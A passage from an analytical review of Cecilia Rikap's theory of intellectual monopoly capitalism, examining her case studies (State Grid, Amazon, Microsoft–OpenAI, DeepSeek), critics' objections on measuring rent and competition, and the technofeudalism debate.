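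Establishing that move would require separating Apple's income from data and its income from other sources. Apple's accounts distinguish services from devices, but services include App Store commissions, which depend on Apple's control of the iPhone as well as on data. Microsoft is a clearer example of the change. Rikap and Lundvall date its shift to 2014, when the company gave cloud and mobile services priority over Windows, which it had long protected through copyright and patents.

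### State Grid and the Chinese state

Chapter 9 covers the State Grid Corporation of China, which, unlike the American companies, started without a world lead in technology. *Becoming an intellectual monopoly by relying on the national innovation system* (Rikap, 2022) uses State Grid to examine how a new intellectual monopoly can emerge. A national innovation system is a country's network of companies, universities, public laboratories and government policies that support innovation.

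The article describes three stages. A firm first innovates mainly in its own laboratories. It then becomes a national intellectual monopoly by outsourcing some research to nearby institutions and keeping most of the benefits. Finally, it does this internationally. Rikap places State Grid between the second and third stages.

State Grid wanted to build ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry electricity over very long distances. It approached foreign companies, including Siemens and Areva, but they all wanted to keep the intellectual property from joint work. State Grid went ahead without them and developed the technology within two years. It could do so because the state had given it research grants and the electricity ministry's former research centres. The National Natural Science Foundation of China helped fund 30% of State Grid's papers.

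The company's research network grew from 79 co-authoring institutions in 2003–2010 to 864 in 2011–2018. It had 12 foreign partners in total in the earlier period, while in the later one 26 of its 100 most frequent partners were foreign. But 99% of its patents and applications were at the Chinese patent office, which is one reason Rikap considers its rise to a global monopoly incomplete.

Rikap found outside co-authors on 78.5% of State Grid's 4,192 papers and outside co-owners on 21.4% of its roughly 122,000 patents and applications. North China Electric Power University, for example, co-authored 8.5% of the papers but co-owned only 1.5% of the patents. She concludes that State Grid keeps most of the intellectual rent.

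In absolute numbers, however, these shares amount to about 3,300 co-authored papers and 26,000 co-owned patents and applications, or roughly eight shared patents or applications for every shared paper. North China Electric Power University alone co-owned 1,792 of the patents and applications, several times the number of papers it wrote with State Grid. By Rikap's measure, State Grid is also far more generous to its partners than Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

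Yet State Grid is the case with the best direct evidence of unfair terms. University researchers who had worked with the company told the political scientist Xu Yi-chong in interviews that it made universities sign a standard contract giving it all potential patent rights. Some complained that it took advantage of their need for funding. Such a contract answers two of the main objections to Rikap's method, because it shows that the partners did not simply leave patents to the company for convenience and makes it less likely that universities held separate patents from the same projects.

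The interviews are hard to reconcile with State Grid's thousands of jointly owned patents, though the company may have made exceptions or the terms may have changed over time. State Grid is the case with the strongest testimony but the smallest gap between papers and patents, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how badly a company treats its partners.

Rikap's evidence that State Grid profits from its patents is indirect. In 2018, China's state-owned enterprises had about 15 yuan in sales of new products for every yuan they spent developing them, compared with 12 for private enterprises. But sales are not profits, and an average for state-owned enterprises may not apply to a regulated electricity utility. Rikap is more cautious here than in the Amazon article, where she writes that the comparison "demonstrated" a predatory relationship. For State Grid, she says the results suggest predation,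 and she asks for more interviews and data on how the company uses and licenses its patents.

### Singapore and Buenos Aires

Two later chapters look at the same relationship from the perspective of places that supply knowledge. Chapter 12 covers Singapore, which invested in world-class universities and tried to become a centre for international research. Rikap and Flacher (2020), in *Who collects intellectual rents from knowledge and innovation hubs?*, question whether this strategy can last, because global leaders, mostly from rich countries, take much of the income from research networks. Rikap found that two Singaporean universities earned little from patents, which fits this argument. But the same is true of universities in many countries, and a full assessment of the strategy would also have to count other possible benefits to Singapore, such as skilled jobs and foreign investment.

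Chapter 13 covers pharmaceutical research at the University of Buenos Aires, which Rikap argues others profit from. A separate study of Argentina, *Evidence on the cognitive appropriation of inventions of the Argentine 'CTI' system*, traces this kind of transfer more directly than a comparison of papers and patents can. It matched information from researchers who had applied for public research funding with 932 patent applications. More than half of the inventions belonged to owners other than the public bodies that had financed the research, and many of the owners were private or foreign. This makes it harder to explain the pattern as the result of papers and patents coming from unrelated research. The study does not show how much the owners earned, or whether they were intellectual monopolies in Rikap's sense.

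## How was the book received, and how strong are the objections?

*Capitalism, Power and Innovation* shared the 2023 Joan Robinson Prize equally with Edith Kuiper's *A Herstory of Economics* and Thomas Marois's *Public Banks*. The European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy (EAEPE) awards the prize to books that broadly fit its theoretical perspectives, so the prize is better evidence of Rikap's standing among like-minded economists than in the whole profession.

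Routledge's page for the book carries five endorsements. One is from Bengt-Åke Lundvall, who co-wrote with Rikap several of the articles on technology companies and a second book, *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021). Another is from Gabriela Dutrénit, who coordinates a Latin American network of innovation researchers and praises the book's policies for developing countries. Publishers choose such comments to sell books. Signed reviews in academic journals are hard to find, and scholars have mostly responded to Rikap in their own articles.

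The book's ideas have nevertheless spread. The Review of Political Economy ran a special issue on intellectual monopoly in 2025, with an introduction by Cirillo, Rikap and colleagues. According to Rikap's openDemocracy biography, she has advised policymakers, legislators or regulators in nine countries and at the European Commission.

### Can anyone measure rent?

In Rikap's theory, leading firms collect rent, but company accounts don't separate rent from other profit, and Baines and Hager argue that nobody can do so reliably. The economist David Ricardo defined the rent of a field by how much more cheaply it produced grain than the worst field in use. Analysts can compare oil wells or mines in a similar way, but most modern companies sell products that differ too much for such comparisons. The geographer Brett Christophers instead defines rent as income from scarce assets where competition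 is limited or absent. Baines and Hager object that almost every asset is somewhat scarce and almost every market somewhat uncompetitive, so this definition doesn't clearly separate rent from other profit either.

Andrew Sayer, another writer on rent, replies that a difference can be real even if its boundary is blurred, and that the most extreme cases matter most. Baines and Hager think this concedes too much, because people use the idea of rent to describe capitalism in general. But Sayer's reply does answer the objection for some of Rikap's cases. If a drug's price falls by 80% when its patent expires and rivals begin selling copies, the fall gives a rough estimate of the rent. Secret data have no expiry date that would allow such an estimate, so the objection is more serious for Amazon than for Pfizer.

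Baines and Hager's own solution is to look for change over time. They studied listed American companies outside finance from 1950 to 2019, using ten-year averages of four measures:

- profit as a share of sales
- dividends and share buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares) relative to spending on buildings and equipment
- intangible assets relative to physical assets
- stock market value relative to GDP

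When the first two measures rise together, they call the process "rentierization". When all four rise, they call it "intellectual monopolization".

Profit margins were high in the 1950s, but companies reinvested much of their profit. By the end of the 2010s, margins had returned to about the same level, yet companies were spending as much on shareholders as on physical investment. Baines and Hager also compared ten industries, which is a small sample. In the 1950s, the more profitable industries had a slight tendency to pay out less relative to their investment (a correlation of −0.30). By the 2010s, they had a strong tendency to pay out more (+0.75).

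Before the 1980s, only the largest drug companies showed sustained intellectual monopolization. It later became more common, mainly among the largest 10% of firms in each industry, but the largest technology companies didn't meet all four conditions until the 2010s. In that decade, the largest drug companies earned a profit of 17.5% of sales, while the smaller half of drug companies lost an average of almost $44 for every dollar of sales. Losses that large are possible because many research companies have almost nothing to sell yet.

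These results support Rikap's claims that the change sped up after 1980 and that large firms gained most. They don't show that the same firms stayed ahead, because different companies can enter the top 10%. Company accounts also can't show whose knowledge a firm used.

The measure of investment also leaves out research. Suppose a drug company spends $2 billion on research, $200 million on buildings and $400 million on shareholders. By this measure, it pays shareholders twice what it invests, even though its research budget is five times as large as its payouts. Baines and Hager count research when they estimate intangible assets, but not when they compare payouts with investment. Some of the "rentierization" they find may therefore be a shift in spending from machinery to research.

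Rikap commented on a draft of their article, and her 2024 article cites its results as evidence that intellectual monopolies are spreading. Rikap's article also follows other writers in tying the size of a rent to the owner's power over those who need the asset. This explains why some rents are large but does not provide a way to measure them.

### Does Amazon escape competition?

Some Marxist economists argue that large companies face more competition than small ones. *Monopoly or Competition* (2026), an article in the Review of Radical Political Economics, uses Amazon to criticise theories of imperfect competition and of "monopoly capital", a 1960s theory in which giant corporations have enough power to set prices. Socialist Project's *A Prime Competitor*, a report for a group that supports Amazon workers, develops a similar argument in more detail. It says companies compete for profit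 across the whole economy, not only with sellers of the same product. A giant company can raise enough money to enter almost any industry, so no leader is safe for long. Walmart once looked unbeatable in retail. A decade ago FedEx and UPS seemed to dominate parcel delivery in the United States, but Amazon now delivers more parcels than either.

Socialist Project also points to Amazon's prices, which in 2023 averaged 4% below Walmart's for identical products and 16% below those of rival retailers overall. Amazon spends more on research and development than any other company, which would make little sense if it faced no competition.

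In Rikap's theory, an intellectual monopoly keeps innovating and may sell in competitive markets. This is therefore a good argument against the idea that monopolies charge high prices and stop innovating, but not against her theory. The report's other evidence supports her. The report estimates that Amazon controls 80% of the American market for online marketplaces, and that its fees can take more than half of a merchant's revenue. Amazon also holds the money from sales for a while before paying its suppliers, which works as an interest-free loan. Socialist Project describes the merchants' businesses as, in effect, extensions of Amazon, much as Rikap does.

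Rikap and Socialist Project disagree about how long intellectual monopolies can keep their power. Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual*, calls the concentration of data and algorithms a "near insurmountable barrier to entry". Socialist Project thinks that rivals could copy or replace Amazon's system. Amazon itself beat older retailers that also had large stores of customer data, which supports Socialist Project's view. But no rival has yet beaten Amazon in a comparable way, so its history cannot settle the question.

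Rikap's account also differs from Baines and Hager's on Amazon. The company has never paid a dividend and has spent only $7.2 billion on buybacks, while Walmart has spent $102 billion since 2009. Because Amazon pays out so little and invests so heavily, it does not fit Baines and Hager's description of rentierization, even though it is one of Rikap's main examples of an intellectual monopoly. In her 2023 essay, Rikap calls an intellectual monopoly a "proactive rentier", which must keep spending on research and data centres to stay ahead. This describes Amazon better, but it also makes rent harder to recognise, because ordinary successful companies spend heavily on research too.

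### Is this still capitalism?

*“Technofeudalism” and “Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism”* (2025), a critical review in the same journal, examines Rikap's framework alongside the more radical technofeudal hypothesis, which is that digital companies have begun to replace capitalism with something closer to feudalism. American Affairs identifies Cédric Durand's *Technoféodalisme* (2020) as the first book-length version of this hypothesis.

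In Marxist theory, capitalists compete by investing and innovating, and profit from workers who must sell their labour to live. Feudal lords instead used force and legal privilege to take part of what peasants produced. In Rikap's summary, Durand thinks leading digital companies increasingly profit as feudal lords did, through monopolies and rents that politics makes possible. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), answers that capitalists have always used force and privilege when it suited them, so digital companies don't need a new name. He also complains that left-wing writers now sound like the neoliberals and far-right authors who use the same feudal language. Durand replied later that year in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*.

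Rikap takes a position between them. She agrees with Morozov that companies still exploit workers, but she denies that this is "capitalism as usual". Private property has always excluded people from things they need, but Rikap stresses, as Pagano did, that control of knowledge can exclude the whole world. Companies with such control also govern others. Rikap notes that patents of monopoly in Elizabethan and Jacobean England granted a right to sell and also delegated the power to rule others in certain matters. She thinks large technology companies now have similar authority over suppliers that remain independent only in law.

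The comparison is useful, but it does not show that the system has changed as much as Rikap says. Car manufacturers also controlled their suppliers' designs, prices and schedules in the twentieth century. To show that something new has happened, she would need to measure how much more of the economy leading firms now direct.

Her evidence on investment is also mixed. She argues that intellectual monopolies hold back growth partly by leaving money idle, and notes in one essay that Microsoft's cash and short-term investments equalled 95% of its revenue in 2020 and 78% in 2021. Yet in the same essay she ranks Microsoft fourth among companies for research spending and says it invests heavily in data centres. Microsoft's cash holdings show that it could have spent more, but not that its monopoly reduced investment across the economy.

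*“Capitalism without Capital” or “Technofeudalism”?* (2025) explains the same developments with more traditional Marxist ideas. In Marx's theory, a commodity's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it. Copying a program takes almost no labour, so the article treats a software company's income largely as rent rather than new value. Companies also use knowledge as capital, for instance to monitor workers and make them work harder, and as a barrier that keeps competitors out. The article concludes that the basic logic of capitalism survives. This explanation does not require Rikap's claim that leading firms take knowledge from others, because a company could use knowledge in all these ways even if it had made every discovery itself.

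The dispute continues, although the two camps overlap. Rikap has written with Durand and endorsed the English edition of his book, *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism*. In August 2026, the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who has done most to popularise the technofeudal hypothesis, set out a Marxist case for it in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*.

### A narrower version of the theory

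Rikap's 2024 article on patterns of innovation is more specific than the book. Economists call the two patterns in Schumpeter's work "creative destruction" and "creative accumulation". Rikap calls her own pattern "creative appropriation" and expects to find it mainly in industries such as software and drugs. She says that not every start-up comes under a leading firm's control. This version of her argument is easier to test because it implies that innovation in other industries should follow a different pattern.

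The article's new case study is the online marketplace where other companies sell software that runs on Amazon's cloud. In January 2023 it had 6,783 registered partners, of which 2,374 offered only one service. Amazon sets detailed technical rules for them, changes the rules often and must approve their price changes. At its 2018 conference, an Amazon director advised partners to specialise. Rikap argues that specialising keeps them from learning how to combine services, a skill they would need to build a rival cloud.

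Specialising is also ordinary advice for a small company, and few of these firms could have afforded to build a cloud. The case of Elastic, whose search software became popular on Amazon's cloud, is stronger evidence. Amazon began to offer its own version, Amazon Elasticsearch Service, which Rikap says pushed Elastic out of the market. Amazon did not own any part of Elastic, so the case shows how a leading firm can profit from another company's invention without buying the company. It doesn't show how often this happens to the other partners.

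### OpenAI and Anthropic

If leading companies keep extending their advantage, newcomers should find it very hard to overtake them in their own field. OpenAI appears to be a counterexample. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and moved ahead of Google with ChatGPT, even though Google had far more data and a long record in AI research.

Rikap answers that OpenAI grew with Microsoft's help and under its influence. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and negotiated an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then the most advanced language model. OpenAI could not have trained such models without Microsoft's computers. Rikap adds that some researchers left over disagreements about the laboratory's direction after Microsoft arrived. After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft quickly added the technology to its search engine, Bing, and committed another $10 billion.

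She repeats the argument in *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (2026), her book on digital dependency. San Román (2026), in *Una lectura para la construcción de soberanía científica y tecnológica*, a favourable review, reports the book's claim that Microsoft made each investment as credit for cloud services. OpenAI therefore had to spend the money with its investor. (The review names Amazon's cloud at this point, apparently in error for Microsoft's.)

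This is good evidence that Microsoft profited from OpenAI's rise and had influence over it. But OpenAI existed for more than three years before Microsoft invested, so it did not begin inside Microsoft's system. The case also suggests that exclusive data gave less protection than Rikap expected. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on text from the public internet, but it lacked computing power, which depends on buildings, chips and electricity as well as knowledge. A company with enough money could have supplied that computing power without being an intellectual monopoly.

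The same question applies to Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Amazon and Google both invested in it in 2023 and supply it with computing power, so Rikap could place it within their systems too. But having two competing suppliers should give Anthropic more bargaining power than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic now make some of the world's most capable models, and a cloud company that wants to sell those models also depends on the companies that make them.

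Rikap's reply works only if some company could count as a counterexample. Almost every AI company rents computers from a large cloud provider, so if renting is enough to make a company subordinate, almost no newcomer could count against the theory. Better tests would be whether the newcomer can change providers, who owns its models, who decides what it researches and how the profits are divided. The 2019 terms favoured Microsoft on several of these points, but they cannot show who has the advantage once the newcomer has grown.

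The Chinese company DeepSeek is a harder case for Rikap's critics. San Román writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all offering DeepSeek's model on their clouds less than a month after its success. This fits Rikap's view that leading firms are the quickest to profit from other people's inventions. But offering the model does not mean that they controlled DeepSeek's research, and anyone else could use the model too, because DeepSeek had released it openly.

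### From intellectual monopoly to digital dependency

*Teoría de la dependencia digital* applies the theory to Latin America. Rikap argues that the "centre" of the world economy is now a few corporations and their home states, rather than rich countries in general. She describes a "twin extractivism" that takes both natural resources and knowledge from poorer countries. Her examples include LatamGPT, a language model that a Chilean research centre developed as a regional alternative. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped fund it, and the centre trained it on Amazon's cloud.

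Another example is Mercado Libre, Latin America's largest online retailer, which runs entirely on Amazon's cloud. Its bill rises as it grows, as it would for any company that rents what it needs. Mercado Libre became a major company while renting from Amazon, so dependence on a foreign cloud did not prevent a local company from growing. Assessing the loss to the region would require comparing Amazon's fees with the cost of building and running an equivalent system locally.

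The book also gives more attention to work than Rikap's earlier writing on AI. Rikap argues that generative AI takes skill out of creative and managerial jobs as well as routine ones. She cites a Microsoft survey in which, among people who used generative AI for creative tasks, those who trusted it more thought less critically. The survey cannot show whether workers lose skills over time, since people who think less critically may be more inclined to trust the software.

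Rikap has made her remedies more concrete since 2021. She now proposes protection for local digital industries, state-owned data centres, open-source AI models, democratic platforms, and cooperation between countries that want to depend on neither the United States nor China. San Román describes these proposals but does not examine their cost. DeepSeek's experience shows why Rikap combines open models with state-owned data centres. If governments paid only for the models, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could offer them on their own clouds within weeks and collect much of the income.
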